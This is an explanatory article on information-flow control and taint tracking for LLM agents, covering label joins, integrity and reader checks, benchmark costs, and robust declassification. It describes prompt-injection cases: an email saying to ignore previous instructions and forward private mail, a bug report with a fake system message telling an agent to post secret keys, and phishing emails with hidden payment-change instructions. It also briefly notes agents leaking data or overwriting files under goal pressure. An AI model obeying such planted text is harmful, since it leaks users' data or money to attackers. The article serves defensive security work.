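# How an AI agent session can regain privileges after reading untrusted content

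## What does it mean for an agent session to be tainted?

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model act through tools such as an email client, a web browser or a payment service. The model reads a request, then calls tools and reads what they return until the task is finished. One continuous run is a session, and all the text the model receives when it produces its next output is its context. Much of that text comes from strangers, who can write instructions into a web page or an email that the model may follow with the user's permissions.

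Information-flow control (IFC) is a family of defences that label data by its source, pass the labels on to anything derived from the data, and check them before the agent acts. In the simplest version, a session becomes tainted when it reads a single untrusted item, which means that it counts as untrusted from then on and can no longer take risky actions.

### The agent loop and the hostile email

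*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that most agents run on. The program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The model never accesses the mailbox or the bank account directly. The program carries out or refuses each request, so it can run a security check first.

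In their example of an attack, a user asks an office assistant to summarize recent emails about a project for the user's manager. The model requests the emails, and the program fetches them and appends them to the conversation. One email, from an outsider, says to ignore previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to the outsider's address. On the next pass through the loop, the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the outsider's sentence as one string of text. If it acts on that sentence, it requests the email tool with the attacker as recipient, and a program with no further checks forwards the private mail. The attacker can do this without access to the user's account, knowing only the user's email address.

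Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is when a model follows instructions hidden in content that the agent was only meant to read. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes the indirect form, in which the attacker plants text where the model is likely to look instead of talking to it directly, and demonstrates it against Bing's GPT-4 chat. Criminals now use prompt injection too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on emails, analysed by the security company Barracuda, that contained an ordinary lure for the human recipient and hidden instructions for the assistant summarising the inbox. Invisible text and HTML comments were common hiding places. One invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority action changing a vendor's payment details. Barracuda gave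 no figure for how widespread the campaign was.

Better-trained models follow such instructions less often, but there are reasons to doubt that training will stop this entirely. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with SQL injection, an older flaw in which a website mistakes a visitor's input for a database command. Programmers could fix that flaw at its root because databases have a boundary between commands and data, but a language model has no such boundary and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and recommends limiting what the system can do by means that do not depend on the model. The post also repeats a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some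 party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taint tracking mechanically applies something close to that rule.

### Labels and the join rule

A label is a two-part tag on a piece of data. The integrity part records how far the source is trusted, and the confidentiality part records who may read the data. In the simplest scheme, integrity is either trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality is either public or secret.

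The values are ordered from less restricted to more restricted, so trusted sits below untrusted, written T ⊑ U, and public sits below secret, written L ⊑ H (for low and high confidentiality). Data may flow upward freely, as when a trusted fact ends up in an untrusted document, but the system has to prevent data from flowing downward.

When a program combines several inputs, the result takes the lowest label that is at least as restrictive as each input's label. This is the *join*, written ⊔. Trusted joined with untrusted gives untrusted, and public joined with secret gives secret. A lattice is a set of labels in which every pair has a join and a greatest lower bound, though agents need only the join. Pairing trust with secrecy gives four labels, with (trusted, public) at the bottom and (untrusted, secret) at the top. Neither of the other two, (trusted, secret) and (untrusted, public), is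 above the other. Their join is the top label, so an agent that combines a private company file with a public web page produces something both untrusted and secret.

Offices need finer distinctions than public and secret, and for them the confidentiality label can be the set of people allowed to read the data. Suppose A, B and C may read document x, while B, C and D may read document y. A summary of both could reveal the contents of either, so only someone entitled to read both should see it:

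{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A confidentiality label can be a set of permitted readers. The join of two labels is the intersection of their sets, and a label rises as its set shrinks. An integrity label can similarly be a set of possible writers, but the join is then a union. If A, B and C could have written to x, and B, C and D could have written to y, then any of the four could have influenced a summary of x and y.

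Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of the reader rule that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer the unanswered emails in an inbox. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not yet allowed to see the figures, has also written. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it may not send Marco a reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply.

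### How one result taints the session

An agent's context is itself a thing made from many inputs, so it gets a label too. In the basic design of Costa and colleagues, the program starts with the label of the opening messages, normally (trusted, public), and updates it each time a message arrives:

new context label = old context label ⊔ label of the new message

Microsoft's Agent Framework is a toolkit that includes an experimental version of FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built. Its documentation gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on a public code repository. An attacker files a plausible report that ends with a fake system message. The message tells the agent to read the file containing the project's passwords and keys and post the contents as a reply.

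| What happens | Label of the new content | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's instructions and the user's request open the session | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| The agent reads the bug report | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
| The model falls for the fake message and reads the secrets file | trusted, private | untrusted, private |
| The model asks to post the secrets as a public comment | inherits the context label | unchanged; the framework stops the call |

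In the third row, the secrets file is the project's own and carries a trusted label, but reading it does not make the session trusted again. A join can raise a label or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. The documentation lists this as a limitation, stating that after an untrusted item enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops that item. Taint that stays until the session ends is *sticky*.

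Taint also spreads beyond the context. In the formal model of Costa and colleagues, a tool's result takes the join of the labels on the request, its arguments and any stored data the tool may read. Anything the tool may write to takes the same label, so a file that a tainted session saves is also tainted.

A sentence the model writes after reading a bug report inherits the report's taint, even though it may owe nothing to the report, because the model's use of its inputs is hard to trace. In ordinary software, an analyst can often follow a variable through the code to see whether an input affected the output. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, note that no code describes what happens inside a model call, so analyses generally assume that every input reached the output. That assumption usually held in the programs they studied: across 2,103 families of open-source repositories,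 12–14% of the values inserted into prompts did not reach the output. Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, counts rewording, influence on a decision and storage in memory as routes by which taint travels besides copying. A search for matching text would miss all three.

Inspecting a model's attention can help rule out some inputs as influences on its output, but not with certainty. Xu and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, an input can affect a transformer's output only through the attention that later positions pay to it. But every input receives some attention, and they also prove that an input receiving very little can still determine the output. Their tool therefore accepts a calibrated error rate. When set to miss about 1% of real influences, it clears 43.9–65.6% of the inputs that had none, provided that new calls resemble those used for calibration. This is better than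 assuming that every input had an influence, but the error rate is an average, and an attacker has reason to look for the cases the tool misses. Nobody can yet identify exactly which input tokens shaped a given output, so a design that must provide a guarantee has to give every later output the label of the whole context.

A session is tainted if a stranger could have influenced what the agent does next, so a tainted session isn't necessarily compromised. Most emails from strangers contain no instructions, but reading one still taints the session.

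### The two checks

Labels have an effect only when the program checks them. Before each tool call, it compares the labels on the call with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies.

The first concerns integrity. A consequential action is a tool call that can do harm, such as sending a message, paying money or changing a file. It may go ahead only if the decision to take it arose in a trusted context and the arguments that matter are trusted too. The arguments need checking because an attacker can do damage without issuing any instruction. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an invoice that contains the attacker's bank account. An agent told to pay the invoice can take exactly the steps the user intended and still send the money to the attacker.

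The second check protects confidentiality by allowing data to go only to people permitted to read it. If a message has reader set S and recipients R, every member of R must belong to S.

The confidentiality check alone does not stop prompt injection, since an attacker can still steer the agent, but it limits the harm by keeping data away from people who aren't allowed to read it. The integrity check alone lets the agent release secrets, but only when its context is trusted, so an outsider cannot have prompted the release. Costa and colleagues point out that this is a form of *robust declassification*, an older idea from security theory. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) generally requires the integrity check for consequential actions, but for tools that send data out it accepts a call that passes either check.

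In the case of the hostile email, the assistant has read the outsider's message, so its context is untrusted and the request to forward private mail fails the integrity check. That request also fails the confidentiality check, because the outsider was never a reader of the private mail. But the user's original request, to send the manager a summary, now fails the integrity check too, because the context is untrusted. The confidentiality check doesn't allow it either. If the readers of an email are its sender and recipients, as Costa and colleagues suggest, the manager was not a reader of the outsider's email, so only the user may see a summary written in that context.

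Designers can make these restrictions less disruptive by letting a person approve a blocked call, which permits that one action without changing any labels, or by hiding untrusted text from the planning model. Without such measures, refusals are frequent enough to cause task failures on benchmarks.

### What the usual threat model leaves out

These guarantees hold against a particular attacker. Kolluri and colleagues trust the user, the tool implementations and the planner model, which selects the tools the agent calls. They do not trust the data sources. Costa and colleagues also trust the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions, and assume the attacker can observe some effects of the agent's actions.

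Trusting the planner model means assuming only that nobody has tampered with it beforehand. Text can still fool the model, but the checks do not rely on it resisting an injection. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FLOWSH* with a command-line tool for agents that enforces the two policies. None of their 19 attack cases succeeded, even when they gave the attacker full control of the model's outputs after an injection.

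Several things fall outside the model, and some of them are common:

- **Hostile tools.** Girrens and Wang observe that tool names and descriptions usually sit in the planner model's context from the start, so a malicious description can bias its choices before any tool has returned a result. Under the usual assumptions that context still counts as trusted. Their own design treats tools as possible attackers, though it too trusts the user's request and excludes failures of the model's alignment.
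- **Mistakes by the model.** Kim and colleagues note that ordinary errors, or pressure to reach a goal, can lead an agent to overwrite protected files or leak private data with no attacker involved. The integrity check is no protection here, because a foolish decision made in a trusted context passes it. The reader check still catches some of the leaks, as it did for Alex and Marco.
- **Indirect leaks.** The tracking covers data that moves from one place to another. Someone who can watch which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the secrets behind those choices. Costa and colleagues accept this knowingly. Noninterference, the stricter guarantee that secret inputs cannot affect public outputs at all, would in their view forbid nearly every public action after a secret read. Timing is outside their model as well.
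- **Wrong labels.** User messages are trusted by default, so a user who pastes a stranger's text into a request passes it in as trusted unless the developer has arranged otherwise. Microsoft's framework treats output from an unlabelled tool as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing safe. For integrity it does. For confidentiality it seems to do the opposite, since a developer who forgets to label a private database leaves its contents marked as fit for anyone.

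### Restoring trust and releasing secrets

Joins never lower a label, so a tainted session can regain its privileges only through a deliberate step outside the join rule, called downgrading. One kind of downgrading is *endorsement*, which relabels untrusted data as trusted and so risks letting a stranger direct the agent. The other is *declassification*, which relabels secret data so that more people may read it. The risk there is that a stranger learns something. Many writers use "declassification" for both, which hides this difference in risk.

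The bug-report agent shows that endorsing content and declassifying data lift different restrictions. If a maintainer had read and endorsed the report before the model read it, the session would have stayed trusted, and the agent could have used its file-writing tool, which the framework closes to untrusted contexts. After reading the secrets file, the agent still could not have posted a public comment, because that tool accepts only public data. Declassifying the secrets file without endorsing the report would have lifted that restriction on the comment but left the file-writing tool closed.

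Endorsement and declassification also call for different kinds of judgement. Kolluri and colleagues let their agent ask the user to endorse a piece of data, and once the user does, the agent may act on it repeatedly without asking again. They considered a similar request for declassification but left it out, reasoning that the decision to release private information depends so heavily on the situation that a person should make it separately for each call.

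An agent session regains privileges after reading untrusted content mainly through endorsement, but endorsement also affects confidentiality. Under the rule that Kolluri and colleagues use for tools that send data, a message can go to any recipient whenever the context is trusted. If someone mistakenly endorses a hostile email under this rule, the attacker can influence the agent's actions and use them to extract secrets.

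## What does permanent taint cost?

Permanent taint hinders an agent only when it still has a consequential action to take after its first untrusted read. This happened often in the cleanest available test, where a simple agent completed about half as many tasks with the checks on as with them off. A later study of almost the same agent on the same tasks uses a different baseline and presents taint tracking as an improvement, because the user has fewer actions to approve.

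### The AgentDojo measurement

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel, banking and the chat program Slack. Costa and colleagues ran it with a basic planner, a plain agent loop in which the model reads every tool result in full. They compared a version with no protection to one with sticky taint, which refused any call that failed the policy for that tool. These runs included no attacks, so the refusals brought no security benefit. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o and with the reasoning model o1, averaged over five runs.

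| Suite | GPT-4o, no checks | GPT-4o, checks | o1, no checks | o1, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 96.2 | 37.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 87.6 | 17.1 |

GPT-4o's completion rate, weighted by the number of tasks in each suite, fell from about 82% to 41%. The banking figure equals six of the suite's 16 tasks. It is the same for both models, and GPT-4o got the same result when the tasks contained attacks. This suggests that the policy sets the maximum completion rate for banking and that a better model would not raise it.

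In return, the checks stopped every attack that the policy was meant to stop, whereas 152 injections succeeded against the unprotected agent. Injections also made the unprotected agent fail at the user's own tasks more often, which narrowed the gap in weighted completion rate from 41 points to 30. With injections present, the rate was about 70% without the checks and 40% with them.

Travel is the exception. With GPT-4o its score rose three points, which is well within the variation between runs. Costa and colleagues explain that many travel tasks use tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks, and none does in this suite. For example, a calendar entry with no other participants reveals nothing to anyone. Reserving a hotel still required a trusted context. With o1, the suite lost seven points.

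But the lenient policy also protects less. With the checks on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted 11 successful injections in the travel suite. Costa and colleagues inspected them and discounted all 11. One travel injection they describe adds a calendar event, which the policy permits. Another only makes the agent praise a particular place in its answer, though a user who cares about honest recommendations might count that as a real attack.

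The number of tasks lost depends as much on the labels as on the policy. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. If one attack uses an email body, every email body is untrusted, including those from the user's colleagues. A company that trusted authenticated internal mail would probably lose fewer tasks, but it would be exposed to attackers who had taken over a colleague's account.

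### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues also sort tasks by whether the right steps depend on the data. Let D be the set of possible states of the user's data, such as every inbox the agent might find. Let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of action sequences that complete task t when the data are in state d, leaving out queries to the model. The task is *data-independent* if some single sequence works in every state:

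⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

Sending the three latest emails to a colleague on Slack is data-independent, because the agent takes the same actions whatever the emails contain. Sending a summary of them is also data-independent, although a model has to read the emails to write it. Checking the three emails for a meeting request, and creating a calendar event if there is one, is *data-dependent*, because the content of the emails determines whether the agent creates an event.

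| Share of tasks (%) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent, no model needs to read the text | 47.5 | 0.0 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| Data-independent, a model must read the text | 47.5 | 90.0 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| Data-dependent | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

These classes make little difference for the basic planner, because it reads the emails before it sends anything, so its context is tainted in all three examples. That is how workspace could lose half its completed tasks when only 5% of them are data-dependent. Most of that loss is avoidable in principle, since the agent could have chosen its steps before reading anything. Designs that hide untrusted text from the planner model take advantage of this.

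Data-dependent tasks are harder to recover, because text that a stranger may have written has to influence what the agent does next, and the integrity check exists to prevent that. Many of the banking tasks, for instance, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which may mean scheduling a payment or updating the user's details. By the shares above, about 20 of the 97 tasks are data-dependent. When such a task ends in a consequential action, hiding the text isn't enough, so someone has to approve the action or the system has to treat some of the untrusted information as trusted.

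### Counting approvals instead of failures

A refused call need not end the task if a person is there to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues therefore propose two measures that count how often the agent needs a person, which they call a human-in-the-loop (HITL) intervention. For a run τ, let v(τ) be the number of tool calls that fail the policy. Then, over n tasks:

HITL load = sum of v(τ) over the completed tasks

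TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τ) ≤ k) / n

TCR@0 is the task completion rate when the agent works without approvals, and TCR@∞ is the rate with unlimited approvals. Both measures assume that there is no attack and that the person approves every call in a successful run. Failed runs don't count towards the load. In most of them the agent kept retrying calls that failed the policy, and Kolluri and colleagues reason that a person would soon have stopped it.

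Five invented tasks show how the measures work for two agents. One has no labels and asks before every consequential action. The other tracks taint and asks only when a call fails the checks.

| Task | Completed? | Approvals, no labels | Approvals, taint tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the user what is in tomorrow's calendar | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Email a colleague a time given in the request, then summarise a web page | yes | 1 | 0 |
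| Book the meeting proposed in an outsider's email | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Carry out three errands listed in a stranger's file | yes | 3 | 3 |
| Find and pay an overdue invoice | no | 4 | 4 |

Excluding the failed task, the HITL load is 5 without taint tracking and 4 with it. The difference comes entirely from the second task, where the agent sends its email before it reads anything untrusted. With no approvals allowed (TCR@0), the agent completes one task in five (20%) without taint tracking and two in five (40%) with it. With one approval allowed per task, both agents reach 60%, and with three, both reach 80%.

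An agent that has no defences and never asks the user anything completes four of the five tasks, or 80%. The taint-tracking agent's 40% looks like a heavy loss next to that, but it is double what the agent that must ask about everything completes without interrupting the user. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations, including that of Costa and colleagues, made the comparison with the undefended agent, setting its TCR@∞ against the defended agent's TCR@0.

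On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, Kolluri and colleagues counted 48.2 interventions for a basic agent that asks about every consequential action, and 32.4 for the same agent with taint tracking. Both completed 62.5% of tasks, so taint tracking reduced interventions per completed task from about 0.8 to 0.5. It also raised the share of tasks completed without any intervention (TCR@0) from 24.3% to 35.5%. The taint-tracking agent still needs human approval to get from 35.5% to 62.5%, but allowing one approval per task brings it to 58.8%.

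The saving here is unsurprising, because the agent without labels asks about every consequential call and taint tracking can only remove some of those questions. Compared with an agent that never asks, taint tracking can only add refusals. The useful comparison is therefore with whatever the user would otherwise be running. GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor, which Kolluri and colleagues give as an example, runs read-only tools without asking and asks before other calls. Taint tracking reduces interruptions for a product like that.

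Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that the checks can replace approvals only where they exist for security. A company that also relies on approvals to catch the model's own mistakes would have to keep them.

Basic taint tracking does almost nothing to reduce the number of approvals a browser agent needs. Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark in which an agent comments on or upvotes posts on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. The pages contain text written by other users, and clicking, typing and following a link all count as consequential actions. The basic agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task, depending on the site and the model, for tasks a person would finish in a few clicks. Taint tracking left that number roughly unchanged, because the page the agent has to act on also taints it.

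### Newer models and longer jobs

GPT-5 is the most recent model for which Kolluri and colleagues report this comparison. Taint tracking reduced the number of interventions it needed from 52.0 to 40.4, though both figures varied by more than 13 between runs. GPT-5 completed 72.3% of tasks with unlimited approvals and 43.4% with none. GPT-4o completed 72.2% and 38.4%, so the newer model recovered only a little of the task completion lost to the checks.

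In *APPA* (2026), Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues tested their own system on 20 invented corporate jobs. In one, the agent checks that an employee's record is on file, logs a ticket and then emails a routine update to all staff. Because the record is confidential, the agent may no longer email everyone once the record is in its context, even though the update contains nothing from it. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88% of runs. Completion fell to 56.5% when the researchers removed the ability to do risky reading in a separate, disposable context, and to 35% when they instead removed the remedies that the system offers after a refusal.

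That last 53-point drop is larger than GPT-4o's overall 41-point fall on AgentDojo, but it is a poor estimate of how much sticky taint lowers performance in general. Kravchenko and colleagues designed the jobs to exercise their system's recovery features, and some of the refusals come from other rules, such as a limit of one release per document. The 35% version also kept some automatic ways of cleaning data, so it wasn't a pure case of sticky taint. The experiment does show that a capable 2026 model cannot get around such restrictions just by planning.

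Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out for two reasons. First, its attacks have stopped working on new models. GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of them in 160 unprotected workspace runs, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. The attack texts are fixed, so this is weak evidence about an attacker who adapts, but it does mean that testing a defence on this benchmark now reveals its drawbacks and hardly any benefit. Second, each AgentDojo task has a single goal, reached by reading and then acting, so they think keeping the main context clean would not change the outcome. That seems too strong, because the basic planner's losses come from actions that follow a read. But they are right that a benchmark of single-goal tasks cannot show how refusals accumulate when someone uses one session for several jobs.

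### How soon a session becomes tainted

In ordinary use, permanent taint restricts a session more when the first untrusted item arrives early and many consequential actions are still to come. If b of a session's m tool calls return untrusted content, at random positions, the first of these comes on average at position (m + 1)/(b + 1). In a session of 20 calls with one untrusted result, that is position 10.5, and nearly half the calls come afterwards. With four untrusted results, it is position 4.2, and 79% of the calls come afterwards. The effect is probably worse in real tasks, because agents tend to read first and act last.

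Agents that operate applications on a computer seem to need untrusted content often. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes a design in which such an agent gets untrusted information through explicit queries. The paper's logs contain 66,175 queries from 6,000 benchmark runs, or about 11 per run. Of these, 47.6% were for free text and the rest were for something narrower, such as a number or a yes or no. The count includes failed queries, and the average doesn't show how many actions came before the first query. Still, at about 11 queries per run, few such sessions would stay untainted for long if each answer went straight into the context.

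Splitting the work among several agents, each with its own context, slows the spread of labels. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with random networks of dependent tool calls and no language model. Some calls introduced a sensitive label, and labels spread by the join rule and could not be lowered. The simulation measured the share of all calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

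The share of calls under the label fell when there were more agents, when agents could pass results directly to each other, and when one agent held most of the sensitive tools. In tasks of 20 calls, four of them sensitive, sending everything through a central coordinator put about five percentage points more of the calls under the label than direct links did. But direct links can be harder to monitor, because the number of connections can grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement stopped the spread completely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that some way of lowering labels is also needed. However, their measure overstates the practical harm, since a high label on a read-only call may not affect the user.

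Gregory and colleagues leave real workloads to future work, and no known study examines real user sessions. No known publication reports how many steps an ordinary session takes before it reads something untrusted, or how many consequential actions follow. The available figures all come from benchmarks and simulations, whose designers decided in advance how much untrusted text the agent would read and what it would have to do afterwards.

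## What does security theory require before a label is lowered?

Researchers in programming-language security have studied this question for ordinary programs, where the code lowers a label with an explicit command, `declassify` or `endorse`. Their central requirement is that an attacker must not influence whether a label is lowered, or what the command applies to, except through values the programmer has deliberately let in. An agent session fails this requirement if it reads a stranger's text and then decides for itself to clear its own taint.

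### Why useful programs break noninterference

The strictest guarantee in this field is noninterference. Take two runs of a program that differ only in their secret inputs. If nobody watching the public outputs can tell the runs apart, the secrets have not interfered with them. For integrity, the two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, and the trusted outputs must match. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (2006), write the condition on a program c roughly as follows, for every label ℓ and all starting states M₁ and M₂:

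if M₁ =ℓ M₂, then c(M₁) ≈ℓ c(M₂)

=ℓ means the two states agree on all data labelled ℓ or lower, and ≈ℓ means an observer who sees only that data cannot tell the runs apart.

Noninterference is attractive because a system built from secure parts is itself secure. But many useful programs have to violate it. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification* (2009), mention a program that publishes the average of a secret list of salaries, and one that hands over information once the buyer has paid. A password check also violates it, because even a failed login reveals that the password is not the one the user just tried.

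Agent tasks that depend on untrusted data, such as booking the meeting proposed in an outsider's email, violate the integrity half of the requirement just as easily, so the designer has to decide which exceptions are acceptable.

### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands sorted existing proposals for such exceptions by what a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. They focused mainly on secrets but also sketched how the four dimensions apply to endorsement.

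| Dimension | A rule for releasing secrets | A rule for endorsing untrusted data |
|---|---|---|
| What | Release only whether a secret number is odd or even | Endorse only part of the data |
| Who | An attacker may not influence the release | Untrusted data may not influence the decision to endorse |
| Where | Release only at marked points in the code | Endorse only at marked points in the code |
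| When | Release a software key only after payment arrives | Endorse only after a signature check succeeds |

A rule that restricts one dimension can fail because it leaves another unrestricted. In Sabelfeld and Sands's example, a shop may release at most four digits of a credit card number for logging with each purchase. This limits what the shop releases but not who picks the digits. An attacker who can ask for different digits each time gets a sixteen-digit number in four purchases. Similarly, a rule that an agent may trust only one short answer from each email gives little protection if a stranger can influence which question the agent asks.

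They also propose four principles as sanity checks on any definition of secure release:

- **Semantic consistency.** Replacing code that contains no declassification with equivalent code should not change whether the program counts as secure.
- **Conservativity.** For a program with no declassification, security should mean noninterference.
- **Monotonicity of release.** Adding a declassification to a secure program should not make it count as insecure, since each one permits more.
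- **Non-occlusion.** A declassification in one place should not hide a leak somewhere else.

A deliberately naive definition shows why the last principle matters. Suppose a program counts as secure if, for any two runs, either the public outputs match or one of the runs declassifies data. This definition satisfies the first three principles, but a program that makes one legitimate release can then leak anything else in the same run and still count as secure. An auditor would make the same mistake by accepting everything an agent session did because its log contained one authorised clearance.

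Sabelfeld and Sands regard a definition's failure to satisfy one of the four principles as a sign of a possible vulnerability that someone should investigate. They do not insist that every definition satisfy all four.

### Robust declassification

Most of the later work concerns the "who" dimension. Zdancewic and Myers introduced *robust declassification* in 2001, and Myers and colleagues adapted it to a small programming language. They begin with a program of one line:

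`if x then y := declassify(z)`

The program copies the secret z into the public variable y if x is true. An attacker who can set x controls whether the release happens. An attacker who cannot read z but can have another secret copied into it controls which secret is released. If the attacker can do neither, the release is robust.

The formal definition compares attacks. Let c[a] be the program with attack a inserted wherever untrusted code can run. Leaving aside runs that never finish, the program is robust if the following holds for all starting states M₁ and M₂ and all attacks a and a′:

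if c[a] looks the same from M₁ and M₂, then c[a′] also looks the same from M₁ and M₂

If one attack cannot distinguish two secrets, no other attack can either. An attacker who interferes with the program therefore learns no more than one who only watches. The designer then needs to check only that the program releases the right things when nobody is attacking it.

Myers and colleagues enforce robustness by checking the code before it runs. The check tracks a *program-counter label*, pc, which covers everything that influenced whether execution reached the current line. Inside `if x then ...`, for example, pc includes the label of x. The check allows a declassification only if both pc and the data are trusted.

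An earlier system by Zdancewic required only the first of these, and Myers and colleagues found a gap in it. Suppose an untrusted variable selects one of two secrets, and the program then declassifies the selected secret on a line that always runs. An attacker who controls the variable cannot affect whether a secret is released but can choose which one.

In an agent, the nearest equivalent of pc is the label of the context in which the decision to downgrade is made. That context is untrusted if the model requests a release after reading a stranger's email, and trusted if fixed code outside the model makes the decision without consulting untrusted data. The integrity check that Costa and colleagues apply to consequential actions likewise requires both a trusted context and trusted arguments.

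### Letting some untrusted data through

Strict robustness rules out some harmless programs. Myers and colleagues describe a program that sells information by letting a customer choose one of two secret items to buy. The choice is untrusted and determines which item the program releases, so the program isn't robust, even though the seller is willing to sell either item.

To allow for this, they add the `endorse` command and a weaker property, *qualified robustness*. When a programmer endorses a value, the analysis treats the result as if it could be anything, then checks whether the attacker has any influence beyond choosing that value. By endorsing the value, the programmer asserts that the security policy does not depend on what it is.

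The paper's longer example is the game Battleship, in which each player names a square and learns whether it holds part of an enemy ship. The program endorses the opponent's move and then declassifies the contents of that square. The opponent may pick any square, but can't make the program reveal two squares in one turn.

Endorsement has a restriction of its own. It must happen where pc is trusted, and code under the attacker's control may not endorse anything. Myers and colleagues illustrate this with a program in which the attacker controls x and z:

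`if x then y := endorse(z)`

`if y then v := declassify(w)`

Here w is secret, v is public, y starts at 0 and z starts at 1. The attacker can set x to 0 or 1, and w is either 2 or 3, so there are four possible runs.

| | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sets x to 0 | v keeps its old value | v keeps its old value |
| Attacker sets x to 1 | v becomes 2 | v becomes 3 |

An observer of v can tell the two secrets apart when x is 1 but not when x is 0. The attacker's choice of x therefore determines whether the secret leaks, so the program violates qualified robustness. The check on the code also rejects the program, because the `endorse` command is inside a branch that depends on x, where pc is untrusted.

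*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) explains that two runs are enough to show a violation of noninterference, but showing a violation of robustness takes four, one for each combination of two secrets and two attacks. Comparing runs with different secrets shows whether information was released, and comparing runs with different attacks shows whether the attacker influenced the release. A single test in which an agent behaves well under attack is therefore very weak evidence that its downgrading is robust.

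### The test for an agent session

The program above works like a session that clears its own taint. The email's content is z, and x is the model's judgement, after reading the email, of whether it is safe. If the model judges it safe, the session treats the content as trusted (y) and may then post a private file (w) as a public comment (v). Because the email can influence the model's judgement, x counts as attacker-controlled.

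A method of clearing taint isn't robust if different untrusted text could change whether the clearance happens or what it covers, other than through a value that the designer deliberately endorsed.

A tainted session fails the requirement even when it correctly judges an email to be harmless, because a hostile email could have shaped the context in which it made that judgement. A better model would wrongly clear fewer emails, but whoever sent them could still influence the decision.

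Asking a second model doesn't automatically help either. If the tainted session writes the question or chooses which parts of the email to pass on, the stranger can influence the answer through that session. The decision to lower the label has to come from something whose inputs the designer controls, such as the program that runs the agent loop.

Robust declassification concerns the release of secrets, but a hostile email can also do harm without any secret, by getting an agent to delete a file or pay the wrong person. For this case, Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, give a matching integrity condition, which requires that the attacker affect trusted data only through endorsed values. They define the attacker's *impact* through the set of attacks that lead to the same changes in trusted data. A small set means a powerful attacker,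 because small changes to the attack alter what happens.

Their rules allow `t := endorse(u)`, where t is trusted and u is untrusted, but reject the plain copy `t := u`. They also reject `if u1 then t := endorse(u2)`, in which one untrusted value determines whether the program endorses another. A self-clearing session has this last form, so the rules reject it even if it never handles a secret.

### How much an endorsement covers

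Myers and colleagues point out a flaw in qualified robustness. The definition treats an endorsed value as if it could be anything, so it can count dead code as live. In one of their examples, a program reduces an untrusted number to 0 or 1, endorses it, and releases a secret if the result is greater than 42. That release can never happen, but the definition counts it as possible. It then misses a second release of the same secret, which the attacker does control, because that release appears to add nothing new. This violates the non-occlusion principle. The check on the code still rejects the program, so the flaw is in the definition, not the enforcement.

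Askarov and Myers measure what the attacker learns. The attacker's *knowledge* is the set of starting states that fit everything observed so far in a run, and it shrinks as the attacker learns more. The attacker's *control* is the set of attacks that would have changed this knowledge in the same way as the actual attack. If every attack would have taught the attacker the same thing, this set contains all attacks, and the attacker has no control over what they learn.

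Suppose a secret h is 7, the attacker picks a number u, and the program publishes whether u is less than h. An attacker who picks 5 learns that h is greater than 5. Any u below 7 gives the same output, but a u of 7 or more gives a different one. The attacker's choice of u affects what the program releases, so the program isn't robust. If the program had already published h, the choice of u would not have mattered, because the comparison would have revealed nothing further.

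To accommodate endorsement, Askarov and Myers leave out of the comparison any attack that would have produced a different endorsed value. That makes it possible to say how far a particular endorsement reaches:

- If the program endorses u, it may go on to compare u with any secret and publish the answer. All the attacks still under comparison agree on u, so they agree on every such answer.
- If the program endorses only the answer to "is u less than h?", it may publish that answer. It may not go on to publish whether u is less than another secret, because attacks that agree on the first answer can differ on the second.

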